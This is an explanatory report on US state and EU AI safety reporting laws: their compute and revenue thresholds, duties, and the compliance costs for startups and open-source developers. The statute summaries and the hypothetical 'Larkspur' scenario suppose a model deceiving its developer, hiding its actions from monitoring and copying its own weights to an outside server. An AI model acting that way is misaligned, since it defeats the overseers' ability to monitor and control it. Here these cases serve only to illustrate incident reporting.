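# AI safety reporting rules: what they cost startups and open-source developers, and whether they improve safety

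## What do AI safety reporting laws require?

AI safety reporting laws require companies that build the most powerful AI models to write down how they manage severe risks, publish part of what they write, and report serious incidents to a government office. California passed the first US law of this kind in September 2025. New York passed one that December, though its legislature replaced the text a few months later, and Illinois followed in July 2026. The European Union's AI Act, a far broader law from 2024, places comparable duties on makers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other firms' products.

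These laws are a small part of AI lawmaking. US states have introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Congress has passed no equivalent law, and the federal government has actively opposed the states' attempts to legislate, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

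Critics argue that the paperwork burdens startups and open-source developers most and makes nobody safer. Supporters reply that small developers are largely exempt and that the public needs the information. Who bears the compliance costs and how much the rules improve safety both depend on the enacted wording, which many summaries get wrong because their writers worked from earlier drafts.

### Compute, weights and severe risk

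Lawmakers wanted to identify the most powerful models without testing them first, so they chose to measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For ordinary language models, engineers estimate it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. For example, training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations (6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13).

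A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. All three states set theirs at 10^26 operations and call a general-purpose model above it a frontier model. A company that trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it is a large frontier developer and has many more duties. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and the EU presumes that any model above it poses systemic risk.

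An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. An open-source model is an open-weight model whose licence also lets people use, change and share it freely. In the state laws, "deploying" a model includes making it available to others for modification or copying, so a frontier developer that posts a model's weights online must produce the same release documents as one that sells access.

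The laws impose four kinds of duty on developers. Developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they will assess and limit severe risks. They must also document each model (for example, in a transparency report released with it), test it for dangerous abilities, and report incidents.

The three state statutes define catastrophic risk narrowly and in nearly identical words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Biased hiring tools, privacy breaches and deepfakes fall outside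 these duties unless they lead to harm on that scale.

### California's SB 53

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to build in a way to fully shut down their models, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom objected that the bill singled out large and expensive models regardless of how people used them. He then convened a working group, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting. Wiener's SB 53, which is much narrower than SB 1047, made parts of that report law.

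Legislators narrowed SB 53 to address opposition, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on September 11, 2025. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. Summaries of SB 53 that include a $10 million fine or an audit requirement describe an earlier draft.

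The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 1, 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework on their websites and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

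When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report no later than the release itself. For a smaller frontier developer the report has seven items:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on use

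A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and report how much third-party evaluators were involved and what else it did to follow its framework. Both kinds of developer can include this information in the system card or model card, the technical document many companies already publish with a model.

Developers file two kinds of reports with the state's Office of Emergency Services. A large frontier developer must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and tells the office about. Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority,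 such as the police, within 24 hours.

There are four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm: tampering with or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers do not have to report any other kind of near miss to the state.

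The public does not see the incident reports or the internal-use summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. Instead, it gets a yearly report of anonymized, combined information about incidents, starting on January 1, 2027. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

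SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. It also protects staff who work on critical safety risks from retaliation for reporting a danger or a violation, and large frontier developers must give them an internal channel for anonymous reports. A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to provide a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a forbidden statement or breaches its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover the penalty.

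Testing differs from the other three duties because SB 53 leaves each company to choose its own tests. A company must describe in its framework how it assesses dangerous capabilities, and then follow that description. The law names no test that a model must take or pass. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A company therefore complies if it follows its framework exactly, even if the framework is vague.

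Whether that is a flaw depends on how much one thinks regulators know. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, defends the approach as a response to an evidence dilemma, in which rules written too early may entrench bad policy but waiting may leave people exposed. It argues that the law lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own risk management, while collecting evidence for later policy. *Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey, 2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of the three state laws, similarly calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both defences depend on the disclosures being informative enough for somebody to act on, which the statutory wording can't guarantee.

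### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced the 2025 text with a law that repeats most of SB 53, including the ten framework topics and the seven-item transparency report. One small difference in wording may matter in court. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, while a California framework must describe how the company "approaches" it.

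Developers file with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Internal-use summaries are still due every three months, but here the office must agree to any change in schedule. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

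New York also created something close to a registration scheme. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which names the company, its offices, its major owners and three contact people. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information in the statement changes. Large frontier developers also share the cost of running the scheme. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, and for more serious breaches the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The office may write further rules, including new reporting requirements.

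Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. It has the same core requirements, with the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The disclosure statement is due every year, and penalties match New York's. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the safety framework requirement starts on January 1, 2028.

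The Act also introduces a yearly independent audit for large frontier developers. The developer must hire an outside auditor with experience in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's framework and transparency rules, where it deviated, and how good its internal controls are. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

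No other US jurisdiction requires such an audit, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. New York nearly did. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that a similar clause was removed from the RAISE Act after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. The Illinois audit is a limited form of third-party verification. The auditor checks that a company did what its framework and the Illinois law require, but need not give an opinion on whether the model is safe.

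Because the three laws share so much text, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national compliance standard. That seems right for the framework and the transparency report, where one document can serve all three states. The registrations, the separate incident deadlines and the audit are extra work. All three laws let state officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own, although Illinois requires the federal rule to include independent audits.

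### The EU's model duties and the Code of Practice

The EU has two layers of duties for general-purpose models. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2, 2026.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act sets the basic requirements for providers of general-purpose AI models. They must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. They must also give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements if they meet certain conditions.

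Article 55 adds duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate their models by standardized methods, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under a separate article, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will.

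The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains in more detail how companies can comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a signatory confirms a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, then gives the AI Office a copy within five business days. It generally submits a Model Report before releasing a model, including its risk assessments, test results and reasons for thinking the model is safe enough. It updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models. The Code also calls for testing by independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when the company can't find anyone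 qualified.

Its deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A single death can require a report, well below the states' 50-person threshold. The Act's fines are also much larger than the states': up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum is $300 million.

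Most of what large developers owe fits in one table. The EU column is for systemic-risk models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit 2028 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement every two years | Disclosure statement every year | Notice to Commission within two weeks |
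| Safety framework | Public; yearly review | Public; yearly review | Public; yearly review | To AI Office |
| At release | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Same, with machine-readable risk summaries | Model Report to AI Office; public training-data summary |
| Internal-use risk | Every three months to Office of Emergency Services | Every three months to Financial Services office | Every three months to emergency agency | No separate filing |
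| Incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
| Outside check | Disclose any use of evaluators | Disclose any use of evaluators | Yearly compliance audit | Outside model evaluation, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

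### One model, from training to release

Suppose a company called Larkspur, with $2 billion in revenue, starts training a model in April 2028, when all the duties above are in force. It plans to use 3 × 10^26 operations to train the model. Larkspur works and sells in all three states and in Europe, and it has signed the Code.

1. Before training begins, Larkspur needs current disclosure statements in New York and Illinois and has to pay its share of what each state spends on running its law. Its safety framework should already be on its website.
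2. Since it knows that the run will pass 10^25 operations, it notifies the European Commission within two weeks. A framework that meets the Code follows within four more.
3. By July its engineers are using early versions of the model to write code. Larkspur assesses the risk of that use and sends summaries to three state offices, then again each quarter.
4. On release day in October it publishes a transparency report, probably inside a system card, with the risk summaries in machine-readable form for Illinois.
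5. For Europe it has the Model Report, the technical documentation, the information for companies building on the model, the copyright policy and the public summary of training content ready by the same day.
6. After release come the yearly framework review, the Illinois audit, the six-monthly update of the Model Report, and renewed disclosure statements.

Suppose that in November, staff discover that the model has been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring system, outside any test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Larkspur must report this to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. If the model also copied its own weights to an outside server, the Code's five-day deadline applies in Europe.

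In the US, a startup with $40 million in revenue that trained the same model would only have to produce the seven-item transparency report and the incident reports and, in California and Illinois, tell its safety staff about their whistleblower rights. The requirements for a safety framework, quarterly summaries, disclosure statements and an audit apply only to large frontier developers, as do the million-dollar fines that are the main civil penalties in all three statutes. Europe has no such revenue threshold. The startup would have to give the Commission the same kinds of documents as Larkspur, though the Code lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways.

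## Which startups and open-source developers do the laws cover?

Few startups train a model large enough for the state frontier laws to apply. Europe's thresholds are lower and cover smaller labs, including some that give their models away. A startup that has never trained a model can still have duties under other laws, which don't depend on training compute, if its product helps decide who gets a job or a loan.

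### Two tiers in the US states

The lower tier in California, New York and Illinois covers every frontier developer, however small its revenue or staff. A startup with a very large model and little revenue must therefore produce the seven-item transparency report, report critical safety incidents and, in California and Illinois, follow the whistleblower rules. It also may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't need a safety framework or have to assess its model for dangerous capabilities.

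The upper tier begins at $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any line of business counts, and so does the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. A lab with $10 million in sales is therefore a large frontier developer if it belongs to a retailer with $2 billion in revenue. A technology giant's revenue doesn't count if the company holds a minority stake in the lab without controlling it. Money from investors isn't revenue, so a startup can raise billions of dollars and stay in the lower tier.

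The laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring. Moving out of state therefore doesn't help developers much. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities insofar as they are doing academic research. California has no such exemption, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart from the Future of Privacy Forum.

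### Europe's lower thresholds

The EU's tiers depend on the model, not on the company's revenue. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, the indicative criterion for a general-purpose model is that it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens just exceeds that threshold (6 × 7 × 10^9 × 2.4 × 10^12), and many small labs can train one.

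The criterion is only indicative because a large model can still be narrow. For example, the Commission says a model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose.

A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can try to rebut that presumption with evidence about the model. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities warrant it.

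A provider that qualifies for the open-source exemption doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation for the AI Office or the information for companies building on its model. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

To qualify, the provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Many models that people call open don't qualify. The guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and those that require very large users to ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences have done for companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

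Charging for the model also ends the exemption. This includes indirect payment, which the Commission says covers cases such as letting academics use the model for free while businesses pay, or requiring users to hand over personal data. Selling optional support or extra services alongside a free model generally doesn't end the exemption. A systemic-risk model can't qualify for the exemption, however open its licence.

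Under the guidelines, anyone who modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification takes more than one third of the compute used to train the original. For an ordinary model, the new provider only has to document its changes and the data it used for them, but for a systemic-risk model it takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

Developers of open-weight models often don't publish their training compute, so the modifier may be unable to calculate a third of it. In that case, the Commission instead uses one third of 10^25 if the original is a systemic-risk model, and one third of 10^23 if it isn't.

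### Four developers

An eight-person startup might sell a tool that ranks job applicants by sending each application to a model that another company trained. Because the startup hasn't trained a model, it isn't a frontier developer in any of the three states or the provider of a general-purpose model in Europe. The European rules benefit it by requiring the model's provider to tell it what the model can and can't do. However, rules on high-risk uses do apply, because the tool ranks job applicants.

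It is harder to tell whether the laws cover a volunteer who fine-tunes an open-weight model. Suppose the original model has 400 billion parameters and its developer used 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train it on 50 trillion tokens. The volunteer trains it further on 100 million tokens of medical text, using about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, and posts the result online.

On a plain reading of SB 53, the volunteer isn't a frontier developer and has no duties, even though the volunteer's version is a frontier model. The version qualifies because a model's compute total includes "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a public archive of AI laws. But the definition of a frontier developer has a separate clause about the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use", and the volunteer used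 about one five-hundred-thousandth of the original amount. New York's definition is the same, according to Gluck.

A court could conceivably read the clause the other way, because the clause refers to the technical definition of a frontier model, which includes the original training run. That reading would classify hobbyists as frontier developers, and it fits badly with the legislature's stated aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

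The plain reading leaves a gap. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and a second company adds 5 × 10^25, the total is above 10^26 and the model counts as a frontier model. Neither company has used 10^26 operations itself, so neither becomes a frontier developer by training this model.

The volunteer also falls below the EU's threshold of one third of the original compute. That threshold is 4 × 10^25, more than 100,000 times what the volunteer used. The AI Act's model duties apply only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and a hobby project may not count as one. Open-source developers face other practical difficulties, but ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than the thresholds.

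The third developer is a lab of 30 people in Lyon that trains a language model with 20 billion parameters on about 8 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 10^24 operations. That is one hundredth of the state threshold, so the lab has no duties under the frontier laws in California, New York or Illinois. But it is ten times the EU's indicative threshold for general-purpose models. If the lab sells access, it has all four basic duties for such models. If it releases the model under a qualifying licence and doesn't charge, it needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. It doesn't have to test for systemic risks or file a safety framework in either case.

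The fourth is a startup that has raised $3 billion, has $30 million in revenue, and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under the state laws, it is in the lower tier and has the short list of duties above. In Europe, its training compute is 20 times the systemic-risk threshold, so it has the same kinds of duties as Google or OpenAI. Publishing the weights would change neither result. Of the four, this is the only startup for which critics are clearly right to complain about heavy frontier-model paperwork, and the heavy part comes from the European rules.

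A startup's position under state laws changes if it grows. *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a recorded conversation between two members of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), mentions a company with few employees that reached an annual run rate of $500 million after about 15 months. The speakers object that California would treat such a company like Google or Microsoft.

The objection is right in principle, but the company would become a large frontier developer later than the objection implies. A run rate is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, while the statute's $500 million threshold is based on actual revenue in the previous calendar year. If the company's monthly revenue had risen steadily from zero, it would have taken in about $317 million over its most recent twelve months, well under the threshold. It would probably pass the threshold in the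 next calendar year and become a large frontier developer the January after that.

### Startups that train no large model

As the job-ranking startup shows, exemptions for small model developers don't determine what a typical AI startup must do. Rules on high-risk uses apply because of what a system decides about people, so they can cover a company that pays a few cents per request to use someone else's model.

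Colorado passed the best-known US law of this kind in 2024. It covered AI that plays a substantial part in decisions about areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance, education and health care. Businesses using such systems would have needed a risk-management programme and yearly impact assessments, with some relief for those with fewer than 50 employees. Legislators postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189, a narrower law that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

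The new law drops the risk-management programmes and impact assessments and focuses on disclosure. A business that uses automated technology to materially influence one of these decisions must notify the people affected. If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain the technology's role and give the person a way to correct wrong data and ask for human review. The developer must document the tool's intended uses and limits for its business customers.

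So the job-ranking startup must give documentation to every Colorado employer that buys its tool, and those employers must give applicants notices and explanations. Neither duty depends on training compute. These duties are lighter than those the 2024 law would have imposed, but they apply to far more startups than SB 53 does.

Europe's list of high-risk uses also includes recruitment and credit scoring. Providers of such systems will need risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment (a formal check against the Act's requirements), although the EU has postponed these duties. Startups are much more likely to encounter these laws than the frontier ones, so a founder who complains about the burden of "AI regulation" may not be talking about the frontier laws.

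### How many developers are above the thresholds?

Most published counts are of models, and they rely on outside estimates because companies rarely disclose their training compute. Crowell & Moring wrote in July 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the European threshold of 10^25 by June 2025, but that count is old enough that it is at best a minimum.

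There are fewer developers than models, because one company can train several. Matt Perault, who leads AI policy at a16z, says lawmakers describe frontier rules as reaching "four or five, six companies". That matches the handful of models above 10^26, but it is a conversational remark, not a count. The number of developers at 10^23 must be many times larger, because a model of that size takes so little to train, but there is no good figure for it.

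Two public lists will provide better numbers for large companies. New York's new office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, as Gluck notes, and the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models. Neither list will show how many startups are in the lower state tier, because those startups don't have to register.

### Compute or revenue?

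The best-developed case against compute thresholds comes from a16z, which invests in AI startups and so has a financial interest in which companies the laws cover. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) argues that neither compute nor training cost separates small firms from large ones. A small team can now raise more than $100 million and spend much of it on training. Such a company may have a frontier-sized model but no legal department, and Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at a16z, says that writing one impact report would substantially slow it down.

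Their second argument is that nobody can say what a model cost to make. One developer may do the initial training on a huge body of text, another may fine-tune the model, and a third may improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. Their example is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on reasoning examples from one of its own models. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000, but that the total is closer to $1 billion if it includes all the research by Meta and DeepSeek behind the model. A threshold of $100 million in training costs could therefore include or exclude this model, depending on which costs are counted.

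They also argue that any fixed computing threshold goes out of date as chips get faster. In the later conversation, Appenzeller calls one "a time bomb" because hobbyists will eventually be able to train a model of that size at home. By Appenzeller's figures, an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^15 operations a second, and chips have become about 1,000 times faster in ten years. One H100 running constantly would need almost 800 years to perform 10^26 operations. After another thousandfold improvement, a single chip would need about nine and a half months. The warning is therefore reasonable if legislators leave the law unchanged for a decade, but rather weak for the next few years.

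Appenzeller and Perault prefer revenue because it shows that a company has a product on the market and can afford lawyers. They admit that a revenue threshold can also be too low, citing a 2025 Colorado proposal that would have exempted only developers with less than $5 million. A Texas proposal that they mention more favourably set the threshold at $100 billion.

The states have already adopted much of this argument. All the expensive duties in the three frontier laws begin at $500 million in revenue. a16z now disputes that threshold, saying it could cover fast-growing startups. Its objection is stronger against the EU's rules, which impose the full set of duties on the developer of any systemic-risk model, regardless of revenue.

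The case for compute is that it correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) quotes earlier research by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler on these advantages. Revenue is a poor indicator of capabilities and risks, because a company with no customers could train a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon. Revenue also arrives after release, when the weights may already be on thousands of computers.

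It seems to me a mistake to treat the two as rivals, since they answer different questions.

The state laws use both compute and revenue because compute is a rough guide to which models need watching, and revenue is a rough guide to which companies can afford to comply.

Measuring compute is harder than the definition suggests. Casper and colleagues are most worried about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The new model can be cheap to train because the teacher's developer has already done the expensive part. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped produce it. If a law doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher, a company can stay under a threshold by training a huge model for internal use and selling a smaller model distilled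 from it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommended a counting method that leaves out the teacher model's compute, while the Commission's 2025 draft guidelines included it. SB 53 lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but has no express rule for teacher models.

Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on a project, including the teacher model, but leave out open resources it got for free. That would address a16z's worry about startups that build on open models. They would still count anything the same developer released in the previous six months or so, since a company could otherwise publish a half-finished model and then finish it without counting the earlier work. They would also let developers leave out work done purely for safety, so that nobody skips safety training to stay under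 a threshold.

### Strong models below 10^26

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than the state threshold of 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high, which casts doubt on the model counts above. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run, according to a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

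SB 53 still covers Anthropic, because a company that has trained even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, and Kaplan wrote "most" models, not all. But for a model below 10^26 operations, SB 53 requires no transparency or incident reports, and the safety framework doesn't have to cover it. California's law encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models, and New York's doesn't. Anthropic can keep publishing system cards for all its models, but these particular rules wouldn't require it to for most of its 2026 releases.

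A startup that used 8 × 10^25 operations to match one of those Claude models would have no obligations under the three state laws. That spares the startup paperwork, but it also leaves a gap for anyone relying on the laws for safety information. Kaplan's disclosure shows that the threshold misses some of the strongest models because training methods have improved. Appenzeller of a16z expects the opposite problem, with a fixed threshold catching too many developers as computing gets cheaper.

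In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that broadly likes SB 53, predicted that a static threshold would miss efficient new models while still flagging older, inefficient ones. It cites a doubling of algorithmic efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take an eighth as many in four years. The EU's rule is less likely to miss efficient models, because its presumption starts at a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models below it.

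California expected to revise its definitions, so by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what it must consider, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can check. Compute meets those criteria better than tests of a finished model's abilities do, though such tests would come closer to measuring danger. The department can only recommend changes, and legislators removed an earlier provision that let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Moving the threshold therefore takes a new law.

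California may make a larger change first. In November 2026 Governor Newsom announced recommendations for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals, and the legislature could add exemptions. If it applied them to every AI company, the eight-person startup and the lab in Lyon would both have new duties in California.

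## What does compliance cost?

No developer, regulator or researcher seems to have published a measured cost of complying with the three state frontier laws or with Europe's rules for general-purpose models. The numbers in the debate are forecasts. The two that people quote most often, 17% and €400,000, come from a 2021 study of a different part of the EU AI Act, the rules for high-risk products such as hiring tools.

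The forecasts are still useful because they list what a developer has to pay for and show which costs a small company can't reduce. They suggest that safety reporting costs little compared with training a frontier model, but would take a large share of a small team's budget if the team had to meet the full European duties.

### The parts of the bill

A fixed compliance cost is the same for small and large developers. For example, a lawyer takes as long to read SB 53 for a company of ten people as for one of ten thousand. A business-as-usual cost is one the developer would have incurred anyway, such as the cost of testing a model before selling it, so it shouldn't count as a cost of the law.

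| Part | Fixed or variable | Business as usual at a large lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reading | Fixed for each jurisdiction | No |
| Documentation | Partly fixed, then more for each model | Mostly, if it already publishes system cards |
| Internal tests | Per model, and more for stronger models | Mostly |
| External tests | Per model | Partly |
| Incident process | Fixed to set up, small for each report | Partly, since security teams already handle incidents |
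| Delay | Grows with the revenue a new model would bring | No |
| Legal risk | Grows with the penalty and the chance of a mistake | No |

The cost of compliance excludes work a company would do anyway, and a startup that has never published a system card does much less of that work. Even an exempt company has to pay for some legal review to find out that it is exempt. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, advises companies that develop foundation models to begin by assessing whether they qualify as frontier developers.

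Delay could easily be the largest cost. Suppose Larkspur, the invented company with $2 billion in revenue, expects its new model to raise revenue by 10%. Each week of delay then costs about $3.8 million in sales, more than any estimate below for a year of paperwork. But none of these laws makes a company wait for an official to approve a model, so the paperwork delays a release only if the model is ready before the paperwork is.

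The expected cost of legal risk is the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size, plus the cost of defending the case. A 2% chance of a $1 million penalty in California adds $20,000. The same chance of the maximum European fine adds $6 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover, though regulators don't usually start with the maximum.

New York will also charge large frontier developers for the cost of running its scheme, but the New York State Senate's text does not specify an amount. If the state spent $5 million a year on it and ten companies split the cost equally, each would owe $500,000 a year.

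### Where the 17% comes from

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated costs for the European Commission while it was drafting the AI Act. The team came from the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. They imagined an average AI product that costs €170,000 to develop and asked what five proposed requirements would add:

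- training data: €2,763
- documents and record-keeping: €4,390
- information for users: €3,627
- human oversight: €7,764
- robustness and accuracy: €10,733

The estimated compliance cost is €29,277 a year, or 17.22% of €170,000. The team listed the tasks under each requirement, estimated the minutes each would take, and multiplied by a wage of €32 an hour, which gave €10,977 for these tasks. Most of the rest was for extra staff and outside services, such as a tenth of a data scientist's time to oversee the system and €5,000 for security testing.

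Some of Renda and colleagues' choices made the estimate too low. Most experts at the team's own workshop thought €32 an hour was too little for AI staff, and the total excludes fees for outside lawyers and consultants. But the team also concluded that existing practice and learning over time would cut the costs by about 36% by 2025, to roughly €18,700, or 11% of the development cost.

### Where the €400,000 comes from

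The second figure is mostly the cost of a quality management system, which the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have. This is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products, with named people responsible for them. Renda and colleagues took their numbers from interviews with one expert, Koen Cobbaert of Philips, who knew what such systems cost makers of medical devices. Cobbaert described a company with 100 employees, one product and no existing quality management system. Six of the eleven people who answered a survey at the workshop thought the figures were the most realistic available.

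Setting up the system would cost that company €80,100 to €160,100, and an outside audit of the system would add €32,550 to €65,100. Information security procedures and their audit would cost another €62,550. Training, documents and a product review would bring the one-off total to between €193,000 and €330,050. After that, the company would pay €71,400 a year, including €62,400 for the salary of one full-time employee who keeps everything up to date.

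Adding the top of the range to the first year's running costs gives €401,450. A company that already has a quality management system would pay much less up front, €117,750 to €174,800.

To estimate how costs change with company size, the team assumed that half of the set-up and audit costs were fixed and that the other half rose with the number of staff. Under that assumption, a 50-person company would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year, far more than half of what the 100-person company would pay.

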